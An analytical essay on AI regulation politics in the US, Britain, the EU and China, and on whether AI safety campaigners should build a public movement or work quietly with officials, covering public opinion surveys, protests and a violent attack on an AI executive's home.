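Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November 2025 Republicans were circulating new language to block the state laws. When that also failed, Trump signed an executive order. A president cannot cancel a state law this way, so he relied on pressure. He directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The White House promised to spare laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI rules since 2016 than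 any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

Most states kept pursuing AI legislation. ABC News reported that legislators, some of them Republican, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a bill requiring developers of the largest models to have an independent auditor check whether they follow their own safety policies.

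In May, Colorado retreated from its 2024 AI Act, replacing it with a law that mostly requires companies to give notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Broadband Breakfast mentions suits over the old law by the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. But a month later, ABC News found no sign that the White House had carried out its threat to sue a state. Perhaps the department had joined xAI's case instead of filing its own. The suits may not be why Colorado replaced the act, because its legislators had already postponed it once over objections within the state.

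The June draft offered the states' defenders something in return for preemption. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to Leicht's *The Flood*, an essay on AI safety money, Congress would pass a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI, make it easier to enforce and strengthen the government's centre for AI standards, while the industry would get preemption of many state laws on AI development.

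Safety groups rejected the draft. They expected a better offer later and needed to keep allies such as unions and child-safety campaigners, who would gain little from rules on catastrophic risk alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has links to the Public First network, ran advertisements against Trahan that, by Leicht's account, ignored the safety provisions and associated preemption with murders and school shootings. Leicht, who liked the draft, fears politicians will now avoid proposing unfamiliar compromises.

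After the November elections, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive. This would be much better for public debate than a ban on state laws, because residents could still ask their state legislature for more protection. However, someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective, probably a judge.

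The industry's complaint that a few states could decide for everyone raises a fair point about democracy. A voter in Ohio can't vote out the California legislators whose rules shape the AI model she uses, whereas Congress answers to voters in both states. This is a good argument for a national law debated openly in Congress, but it gives little support to the ban on state rules proposed in 2025, which would not have replaced them with federal ones.

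### The race with China

Trump has justified preempting state AI laws mainly by pointing to China. He said the contest for AI superiority made it too risky to let states clutter the rules for such an important industry. Campus Technology's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for AI* (2026) reports that the March proposal to supersede state laws also aimed to "win the AI race". The idea dates from the start of his term. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* quotes the administration's July 2025 action plan, which described "a race to achieve global dominance", and says the White House believed a hands-off policy would best ensure an American victory. The same article describes the administration's later policy as more cautious.

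The argument that AI is a race with China changes what people have to prove before anyone takes their questions seriously. If a parent asks a legislator to make companies test chatbots before children use them, the two would normally discuss whether the tests work and what they cost. If AI is a race, they must also discuss whether testing would let China take the lead. The parent knows nothing about that, and the officials who do can't share most of what they know. Slowing AI development starts to sound like surrender, even though most Americans tell pollsters they want to slow down.

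The argument still holds if safety rules would noticeably slow American companies, China would not slow down as well, a short lead brings a lasting advantage, and falling behind is more dangerous than an accident caused by hurrying. Each of these assumptions is open to dispute, and a government that published its evidence on them would widen the debate. American leaders have more often treated all four as settled. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down such cooperation despite progress at his summit with President Xi Jinping. His refusal leaves untested the assumption that China would not slow down.

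### How the White House Accord came about

The main federal response to a run of AI safety failures in 2026 was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the accord on 29 September, about a week after the idea arose.

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the pledge to a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for Xi the week before. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, Zuckerberg then discussed some principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests, and he and administration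 officials helped shape the text. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

None of these accounts mentions a union, consumer group, state official or independent scientist taking part, and nobody published the draft for comment. The Speaker's role was apparently a dinner conversation, so Congress as a body had no part. The executives had already agreed to the text by the time Trump posted it on social media late that day.

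Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the pact "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It had no penalties or timetable. However, according to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

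An advantage of quick private negotiation is that it got fierce rivals to accept outside audits within days, when Congress had spent years without passing a general law on AI safety. Both Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord a start, and its text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". But David Sacks, Trump's adviser, presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, which makes further rules sound unnecessary. If legislators come to agree that they are, the accord will have ended the debate before most people had a chance to take part.

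### What happens to public comments

In February 2025 the White House asked the public for suggestions for its AI action plan and received more than 10,000. Many came from writers and artists who objected to companies training models on their work, but the plan left copyright out. In its submission, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws, and under the plan, federal agencies would consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. OpenAI's submission may not have counted for more than the artists' submissions, since Trump's advisers already favoured light regulation.

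That September, the White House asked the public which existing federal rules unnecessarily hinder AI. People who thought there were too few rules could still write in, but the White House had not asked whether more were needed.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement of its view that a law like Colorado's is invalid wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as a proposal.

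In the United States, public comments have legal force mainly when an agency makes a binding rule. The agency must then respond to significant objections, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored them. The government has no comparable duty when it issues action plans and policy statements or makes voluntary agreements. Because the administration governs AI mostly through these instruments, it can ask for the public's views without having to respond to them.

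### Britain

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July, when it set out its plans for Parliament. Ministers then kept postponing the bill. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that in October they were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. Without a bill, members of Parliament have no text to amend, and constituents have no specific proposal to ask them to support or oppose.

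Parliament's select committees partly fill the gap. Anyone can send a committee written evidence, though its members choose whom to question in person. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of a power to stop a dangerous system and the lack of protection for whistleblowers. The committee's members come from three parties. By convention the government replies to such reports, but it need not follow their recommendations.

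Eighteen days after the report came out, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models. According to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, he spoke after a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service. So the government was warning people about AI while arguing against a law, the most obvious thing they might ask for. His worry has some basis, since companies have released some AI products later in the European Union than elsewhere, though they have generally released them in the end. If only international agreements can govern AI, decisions about it also move to meetings where British residents have even less chance to speak.

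British consultations can change policy when a well-organised group cares about the result. In December 2024 the government asked whether AI companies should be free to train on copyrighted work unless the owner objected, which was its preferred option. It received more than 11,500 replies, and only about 3% of those who used the online form supported that option. Musicians and authors campaigned against it at the same time, and ministers backed away from it. People worried about losing control of AI have no comparable industry behind them.

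### The European Union

The EU gave outsiders more formal chances to speak than Britain or the US government did. The European Commission consulted on its plans in 2020 and received 1,215 contributions. The elected Parliament and the member states' governments then spent more than two years amending the AI Act, which became law in 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants joined when the Commission organised a code of practice to spell out what makers of general-purpose models must do, although the model makers also got their own workshops with its drafters.

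These channels mostly reach people who already follow the subject. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a German telephone survey of 1,506 people from June 2023, two weeks after the European Parliament had voted on its version of the act. It used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which answers depend on which others. Whether people had heard of the EU's plans depended mainly on how interested they were in AI and whether they had looked for information about it. Support for legal limits depended more on politics and on whether people thought the EU's rules were adequate. An open consultation therefore does little for people who might have strong views on AI but have never heard of the law.

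The postponements show that winning a public argument may not settle it. The act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, but that November it proposed postponing the rules until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. It presented the change as simplification, a subject that seems too dull for most voters to follow. The Parliament still had to consider the proposal, so opponents could lobby elected representatives, an option Americans did not have with Trump's executive order.

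### China

China's leaders openly warn about AI. Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. The national AI safety framework published that September lists loss of human control as a risk. Officials, scholars at approved institutions and companies can discuss these dangers in public, and ordinary people can comment on many draft rules.

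Those comments sometimes influence the final rules. In April 2023 the internet regulator published strict draft rules for generative AI. Companies and scholars objected that developers could not guarantee that all their training data were accurate. The final version, published three months later, required developers only to take effective steps to improve the data, and it exempted systems that the public can't use. The rules also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power.

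In China, people can criticise a rule's details much more safely than the party's right to make it. A Chinese counterpart of PauseAI could not organise marches or back rival candidates, and censors can remove a discussion that officials come to dislike. The state can warn the public about AI and also decide when people should stop discussing it. Debate is narrowed differently in the United States, where federal officials may attack a law that an Illinois resident helped to pass, but she can campaign against those officials at the next election.

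### What people in seven countries would choose

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested whether governments' choices match what people want. In December 2025, the month of Trump's order, they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Respondents came from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

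The study used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random, to measure how much each feature affects their choices. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in their aim (protecting people's safety or strengthening innovation), who would write them (governments or technology firms) and where they would apply (nationally or internationally).

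Safety influenced respondents' choices most. They chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56% of the time and those that put innovation first roughly 44%, a gap of about 12 percentage points. This gap understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. Where the aims differed, respondents must have chosen safety about six times in ten. Their preferences for governments over firms, and for international over national rules, were only about a quarter as large.

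A six-to-four split is a clear but not overwhelming preference. People picked the proposal shown first on the screen almost as often, 56% of the time, though random ordering keeps this habit from distorting the results. Support for having some regulation was much stronger, averaging 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it fell just short of statistical significance, although Chinese respondents gave the highest average support for regulating AI. It is hard to know how freely people in China answer such questions. Americans also preferred government authority to self-regulation by firms, which is a problem for the accord. They had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. So a president who refuses to negotiate with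 China is not defying strong public demand in either country.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared "elite" respondents, meaning those with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, with everyone else. Elite respondents favoured safety over innovation less strongly, but they favoured government over company authority more strongly, so they were not simply taking the industry's side. The researchers had not planned this comparison, which makes a chance finding more likely, and the elite respondents were not politicians or officials. But officials, expert witnesses and people who respond to consultations probably come disproportionately from this group. If so, governments that listen mainly to them would underestimate how much the wider public cares about safety.

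The experiment did not mention the race with China or any drawbacks of safety rules. Some respondents might have chosen innovation if they had read that safety rules would eliminate jobs or let a rival pull ahead. Adding those claims for a random half of the sample would show how much they change people's views.

### The case for letting governments decide

Many people would say that none of this is a problem. Voters elect governments to make decisions that most of them have no time to study, and nobody expects a national debate before regulators approve a medicine. Ministers see secret intelligence about rival countries and attacks on AI systems. AI also changes too fast for long consultations to keep up, and open processes tend to overrepresent the people who are angriest or best paid to attend. On this view, a government may reasonably put innovation first even if a survey shows that 60%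 would choose safety, and voters can remove it if they dislike the result.

Lundgren and Tallberg repeat the warning that such rules lose legitimacy, but they base it on research on other subjects and did not test it for AI. Governments have kept many unpopular rules in place for decades.

The defence applies only to decisions for which someone is accountable. A medicines regulator works under a law passed by a legislature, publishes its reasons and can lose in court. That kind of accountability justifies leaving experts to decide how to test a model. The defence is much weaker for the accord, whose chief author was the head of a company it covers, or for the ban on state laws, which some members of Congress voted for without knowing it was in the bill. British ministers have a stronger claim to the defence because they face questions in Parliament, but they are using it to justify the absence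 of a law.

Elections are also a blunt way to hold governments to account for AI policy, especially when so many voters agree with neither party on it. Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue of the 2026 campaign, yet the result gave Democrats both chambers of Congress and may bring a federal standard. The voters who did the most to change the prospects for preemption were mostly voting on other issues.

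## Should campaigners mobilise the public or work quietly with officials?

Campaigners who want stricter AI rules can try to get voters to demand them, or they can work quietly with experts, officials and company staff, which is known as the insider strategy. Its defenders think a mass movement would ruin what the strategy has achieved, but its critics think it has achieved little that lasts.

### The case against a movement

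In his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht urged donors to keep their distance from anyone trying to organise the public around AI safety. The essay appeared two weeks before two leaders of MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Leicht took the book's title as a sign of how simple a popular message would have to be.

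He expects a movement to get stuck on crude demands. Useful AI rules change with the technology, because they depend on factors like how close Chinese companies are to American ones. If campaigners had built a movement around halting AI at the level of GPT-4, its central demand would be unworkable today. A few experts can drop an outdated demand in one meeting, but people who joined a movement because of that demand may feel betrayed if it is dropped.

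A movement also needs a way to tell whether it is succeeding. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could see from the number of deaths what still needed doing. Nobody can measure changes in the risk of extinction, so Leicht expects other causes to take over the movement, especially hostility to big companies. Politicians could then please its members with a law that sounds tough on AI but does nothing about catastrophic risks.

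This argument is persuasive about detailed rules, but less so about PauseAI, an international group that has campaigned since 2023 for a halt to advanced AI development. Leicht says AI safety has no goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union, which united British voters with very different motives, but PauseAI's goal is that ambitious. Leicht also thinks a pause is a bad idea, but that doesn't settle whether a movement could stick to that goal.

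Leicht also fears that organisers would undermine the public support that already exists. When the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws in July 2025, senators believed that the opposition was genuine. Much of it came from populists such as the broadcaster Steve Bannon. If AI safety donors had paid to organise that opposition, the ban's supporters could have called it astroturf, meaning a paid campaign made to look spontaneous. Leicht argues that a politician doesn't care much about 5,000 activists' votes but treats the activists as a sign of what many more people think, and they are no longer a useful sign if someone recruited them.

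However, campaigners can face this accusation even if they don't build a movement. Industry leaders blame a few rich donors for public alarm about AI, and they did so even when PauseAI's protests drew only a few dozen people.

Leicht also fears that experts would be blamed for protesters' conduct. Most people know little about AI safety, so they would judge it by whoever was most visible. The field has already suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and donor convicted of fraud. Opponents could use any protester's mistake against researchers who had nothing to do with it, especially if the same donors funded both groups.

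Leicht recommends public pressure from small groups that each speak for one set of people on one subject, such as Encode, a youth organisation that worked on laws against sexual images of children. Others could speak for workers or artists. He objects to a general AI safety movement that safety donors set up themselves.

### Do politicians agree more when nobody is watching?

One theory of Congress supports the insider strategy. *The rise and importance of Secret Congress*, a 2021 Slow Boring article by Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon, argues that American lawmakers reach agreements across party lines because few people are paying attention. Its examples include a major rewrite of schools policy, a ban on plastic microbeads in beauty products, and $35 billion for clean energy research. Over the same years, Congress deadlocked on high-profile issues such as gun control and immigration.

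The theory depends on what each party gains from a bill. Suppose a Republican president champions a law on testing AI models, and a Democratic senator likes it. She can support it and take some credit at home if few voters are watching. But if the whole country is watching, her vote gives the president a victory, and a primary rival can attack her for it. The political scientist Frances Lee found that the parties in Congress move further apart on an issue when a president champions it. Yglesias and Bazelon conclude that campaigners should educate congressional staff and help interested members with their bills, instead of building a mass membership to demand change.

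Most of the evidence for working quietly is a list of laws that passed quietly. A proper test would also count the bills that died quietly, as most bills do. Some of the laws may also have drawn little attention because everyone supported them, since reporters look for conflict. Lee's research is more rigorous, but it concerns presidents, and voters can care about an issue that no president has taken up.

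The theory's supporters also apply it too broadly. Daniel Stid, who writes about American democracy, credited the "secret" Congress with the infrastructure law, the CHIPS and Science Act and the Respect for Marriage Act. All three made national news, and infrastructure was one of President Biden's main promises. If the theory covers laws this prominent, it is hard to see what evidence would count against it.

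Congress has already tried handling AI quietly. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* describes a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats that published 85 recommendations at the end of 2024. All 24 members supported the recommendations, but hardly any became law. Low public attention apparently helped the members agree, but it also gave their colleagues no reason to act. The most prominent AI law that did pass, the Take It Down Act, bans publishing intimate images without consent, including images made with AI. Voters can easily picture that harm, and First Lady Melania Trump campaigned publicly for the law.

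The ban on state AI laws fits the theory poorly. It passed the House while few people knew about it, and publicity then united Republicans and Democrats to remove it. In a later essay, *Seductive Salience*, Leicht accepts that public attention works well for stopping things. The people who defeated the ban ranged from Nashville musicians to listeners of Bannon's show, and they only had to agree that they disliked it. They have agreed much less since the debate turned to what the law should require.

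A bill from September 2026 suggests that the two approaches can work together. According to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating AI safety legislation that had a better chance than any other of passing before 2027. A public warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, prompted the negotiations. Coxon said that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The senators negotiated in private, in line with the Secret Congress theory, and this may have made it easier to compromise.

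### The case that quiet work has failed

Critics of the insider strategy argue first that governments can easily undo its results. Their usual example is Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded on his first day back in office. But any president can cancel a predecessor's order, however popular it is. A contributor to the discussion of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* instead says it was careless to push for an order that only one party supported. The order's fate is therefore a better argument for passing laws with votes from both parties than for organising marches. Britain's AI Security Institute, another result of insider work, survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024.

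The European Union's AI Act is stronger evidence for the critics, because the European Commission proposed postponing parts of it after companies complained, even though an elected parliament had passed it.

Another example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that applied only to the largest and most expensive models. It required safety plans, yearly outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. AI companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill on the same subject, and New York then passed the RAISE Act. Quiet work can therefore produce laws, though perhaps only ones the industry will accept. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* goes too far in treating the SB 1047 veto as proof that moderation gains nothing, on the grounds that companies will block any rule worth having.

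The critics' other main argument is that companies have the most influence when the public is not involved. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) describes how technology executives persuaded the president in May to drop a planned order on AI, although many of his supporters favour regulation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that in Britain, AI companies and their allies held more than 530 meetings at ministerial level, outnumbering everyone else by 8.7 to one. It concludes that votes beat money only when the dispute is public.

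He relies partly on a well-known study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions, which found that the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did. He thinks this describes politics when few people are paying attention. His example of a highly public dispute is Britain's Online Safety Act, which makes platforms responsible for harmful content. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it and technology companies lobbied against it, but the government has strengthened it because parents in every party want children protected. Public pressure does not always succeed, and he concedes that years of marches for gun control in America have produced very little federal legislation. He thinks AI is different because resentment of the industry's wealth crosses party lines, though this agreement may not last if the parties' supporters continue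 to polarise.

Leicht replies that supporters of regulation can bargain without a movement because they have well-funded organisations, good connections in Washington and the prospect of more public support later. He therefore rejects the comparison to a contest between "scrappy NGOs" and the tobacco industry. Public First had raised $80 million by June, which supports his point about funding, but safety groups had no known part in drafting the White House Accord, so it does not support his point about access.

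PauseAI argues for public pressure using the example of a politician whom an expert has convinced that advanced AI is dangerous. She does nothing, because none of her constituents write to her about it, while the industry and her own government both want investment. The group says a member of the European Parliament told its conference in Brussels in February 2026 that she agreed with its position but needed more public support. One sympathetic politician at a campaigners' event is weak evidence, and she may have been making a polite excuse. Her reasoning is nonetheless consistent with polls in which most people worry about AI but few base their vote on it.

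Protesters have sometimes beaten a powerful industry without waiting for a disaster. *Go Mobilize*, a study of the campaign against genetically modified crops, credits protests with winning a de facto moratorium in Europe in the late 1990s. This is more encouraging for campaigners who want to stop AI development than for those who want a well-designed system of audits, because the protesters were trying to block a technology.

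### What Social Change Lab found

Much of the research that supporters of a public movement cite comes from Social Change Lab, a British organisation. *AI is on the march*, by three of its researchers (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), examined how campaigners and charities were responding to AI. They found a small movement, concentrated in rich countries and divided between people working on present harms and those working on extinction risk. Civic groups working on AI safety received less than 0.1% of global AI funding. The researchers recommended better coordination and more money for local organising.

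These findings describe how weak the movement was, but they do not show that a stronger one would change policy. Almost any campaign's budget would look tiny beside what companies spend on AI. Rogers and colleagues based their claim that movements suit the problem on what had happened in other causes and on AI's fast, unpredictable development. Social Change Lab also advises donors on which movements to fund, so it has some interest in the answer.

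Social Change Lab argued in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025) that movements grow when people share a grievance, a shocking event makes it urgent, leaders tell a convincing story about it, money and media attention are available, and the political system is open to change. In June 2025 it thought AI lacked most of these conditions. It said people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it", although Pew found in the same month that about half of each American party's supporters were more concerned than excited about AI.

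By late 2026, more than 800 groups in 49 American states were organising against data centres, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, and a petition with about 1,800 signatures had stopped one project in Pennsylvania. But hardly any of these people were campaigning about loss of control over AI. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* found that only just over 1,000 people had committed to a march on Washington inspired by Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

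Waging Nonviolence also lists earlier successes, all of them in campaigns against particular harms. Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023 over digital replicas and AI-generated scripts, and Google left a Pentagon drone project after its employees protested. The article mistakenly credits San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition to anger over the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit, but Williams was not arrested until 2020.

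### Do confrontational protesters help or hurt moderate ones?

Leicht fears that protesters will discredit experts. This would be a case of what sociologists call the radical flank effect, in which a movement's most confrontational members help or harm its moderates. Confrontation may make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make everyone in the movement look dangerous.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they read about it alongside a group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical aims alone did not have this effect. The radical tactics apparently made the same moderate group seem less extreme.

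Insulate Britain is the best-known real-world case. On 13 September 2021, 92 people gathered at five motorway junctions to demand that the government insulate the country's homes, according to *‘We’ll be hated, but it will stir things up’*, a Guardian article archived by News Sniffer. The group had fewer than 200 active members. Snaith, in *Could the policing bill stifle Insulate Britain and other disruptive climate protests?*, counted protests on 18 days that year and more than 850 arrests. The London Economic reported that within three weeks half of Britons strongly opposed the protests, and as many as 73% thought the protests were hindering the group's cause. Yet national newspapers printed the group's demands, which made the dull subject of home insulation well known.

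In February 2022 Insulate Britain announced that it had failed. The government later promised £1 billion for insulation, and Climate Emergency Fund's *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation* presents this as the protesters' achievement. The fund gave Insulate Britain its first money, so it is not a neutral source. Energy prices had also soared by then, which gave any government a reason to insulate homes. The protests may have contributed, but nobody can say how much. They also made things harder for other protesters, because Prime Minister Boris Johnson responded by asking for new powers against disruptive activists.

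Surveys offer slightly better evidence. For Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, pollsters questioned the same 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25 motorway around London. The researchers found signs that the campaign increased support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, but they had no comparison group, so other climate news may have contributed.

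A randomised trial avoids that problem. In Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Britons who read an article about disruptive protests were more likely to name the environment among the country's top problems and slightly more likely to support climate policies. But they were no more concerned about climate change, and were less likely to call themselves environmentalists. Confrontation can apparently make people think more about an issue while making them less willing to identify with those who raised it.

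Social Change Lab warned that the effect may be strongest in large movements, where people can easily tell radicals from moderates, and Leicht, on the other side of the debate, makes nearly the same point about AI. Britons had known Friends of the Earth for decades before Just Stop Oil existed, but few people could explain how PauseAI differs from the more confrontational Stop AI, or how either differs from a research institute that tests models.

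### The hunger strikes and the attack on Sam Altman's home

In 2025 a handful of activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike to protest against developing superintelligent AI. Michael Trazzi spent a week without food outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He told Transformer that he had been to a small, brief PauseAI protest and wanted to do something harder to ignore. The strikers made their demands of AI laboratories, whereas climate hunger strikers have mostly made theirs of governments.

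A hunger strike harms only the striker and delays nobody, so it is unlikely to anger people as Insulate Britain did. But it also offers less of the contrast that helped moderate groups in the experiments. Nobody appears to have surveyed the public about the AI strikes. Trazzi points to the attention they got in the media and online, but that attention did not bring out large numbers of protesters. A demonstration he organised outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 attracted between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

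Violence is a much greater danger to the movement. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, had allegedly made a threat. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his bag with the names and addresses of other AI executives. Within two days police arrested two more people, who reportedly had no connection with him, over shots at Altman's house.

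The man arrested for the first attack had written about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Its rules already forbade members to do anything illegal in its name, but a group with an open chat channel can't choose who reads it or posts in it.

Simpson and colleagues' experiments do not show that such an attack helps moderates. Their participants read about groups with separate identities, whereas news reports linked the suspect in the attack to a group that rejects violence. People may also react differently to a real attempt to burn down someone's home than to a description of a faction's tactics.

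Many people online cheered the attack. Transformer quotes social media users, some posting under their full names, who joked about it or asked where they could donate to the suspect's bail. People who post such comments are not a representative sample, and no pollster seems to have published a survey about the attack, or about AI safety groups since it happened. Quinnipiac polled Americans in March and September and found little change in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good. The attack therefore did not visibly change opinions of the technology, though the polls did not measure opinions of campaigners.

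According to Transformer's article, organising would make violence less likely by giving angry people something else to do. Its example is the climate movement, which has warned of catastrophe for decades with few attacks on oil executives. This is plausible, but the suspect had found an organised group and, if the charges are true, attacked anyway. Leicht's argument also has a gap, because public warnings about extinction will continue whether or not anyone builds a movement, and a violent person could act on them either way.

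Moderate organisations can at least publicly distance themselves from inflammatory rhetoric. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, within weeks of hiring him, after clips circulated of him talking about people going to AI laboratories and burning them down. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would want AI shut down once they understood the risk.

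### Can one coalition hold everyone?

In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind in Britain's biggest AI protest so far. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group founded by Harry Atkinson and Frieda Lurken, who also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Many of the marchers described in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* had come for reasons other than fear of human extinction. Three picture-book authors and illustrators were angry that AI companies had used their work. Others talked about data centres and water, and one speaker hardly mentioned AI and focused on the power of technology companies.

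The marchers could protest together because they all agreed on a short message, to slow down. Their remedies were harder to reconcile. A musician suggested licensing only legitimate uses of AI, which might please an illustrator but would do little to stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model for an approved purpose. Several marchers thought AI was mostly good for frivolous things, which would give them little reason to campaign for a treaty against superintelligence.

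Supporters of a broad coalition think the safety movement has no alternative. Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that safety arguments would never match the industry's money without organised groups behind them. He said people come to protests about jobs, children and surveillance, and that these concerns are all symptoms of a few unaccountable companies gathering too much power. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* describes a small coalition of this kind in Pittsburgh, which includes an effective altruism club at Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Pittsburgh's student Democrats, and two unions with about 1,000 members each. Unions bring far more people than a student club can, but a coalition whose only party organisation is Democratic will find it harder to win over Republicans.

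Many people in AI safety think that campaigning on a wider range of issues would sacrifice too much. Leicht fears an "omnicause", a movement with so many aims that whatever law finally passes leaves out extinction. One critic, commenting on Transformer's article, objected that unemployment is a problem for governments to manage but not a safety problem, which would make campaigning on jobs a diversion for safety groups. He also rejected the organisers' principle of putting the worst-affected people at the centre, because extinction would affect everyone.

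The other partners would also give something up. A union that wants to stop employers from replacing its members gains little from a rule requiring AI laboratories to test for bioweapons. If preventing extinction becomes the coalition's main demand, parents and workers will turn out to protest, but the bill will address a danger that few of them came to protest about. Akshyae Singh, who trains online creators to explain AI safety and grew up in India, told Transformer that a solution designed without people like him would not benefit them.

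Working in a coalition can make it harder for safety groups to accept a compromise in Congress. In one case, they rejected the preemption draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan partly to keep unions and child-safety campaigners on their side, though a safety group working alone might have accepted it. Whether rejecting the draft was a mistake depends on whether the new Congress passes something closer to Trahan's later proposal, which is better for the whole coalition.

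Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement survived many internal disagreements because everyone in it wanted to limit warming. She was unsure whether AI campaigners could find a similar aim. "Slow down" may be the closest they have, since most Americans also choose it in polls. It can hold a coalition together while members are trying to block something, but once legislators ask which systems should slow down and who decides, they will have to choose between their own priorities.

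### Can AI still be kept out of the spotlight?

Working quietly with officials depends on the issue drawing little public attention, and the two sides disagree most about whether that is still possible. Leicht accepts that voters will soon see AI as a major issue. He thinks this will make policy erratic, because people will blame AI for any rise in unemployment, whatever the cause, and politicians will attach AI to causes they already support. His example is a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which he calls "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea". Safety campaigners had helped interest Sanders in AI, and he made it part of his long fight against corporate power.

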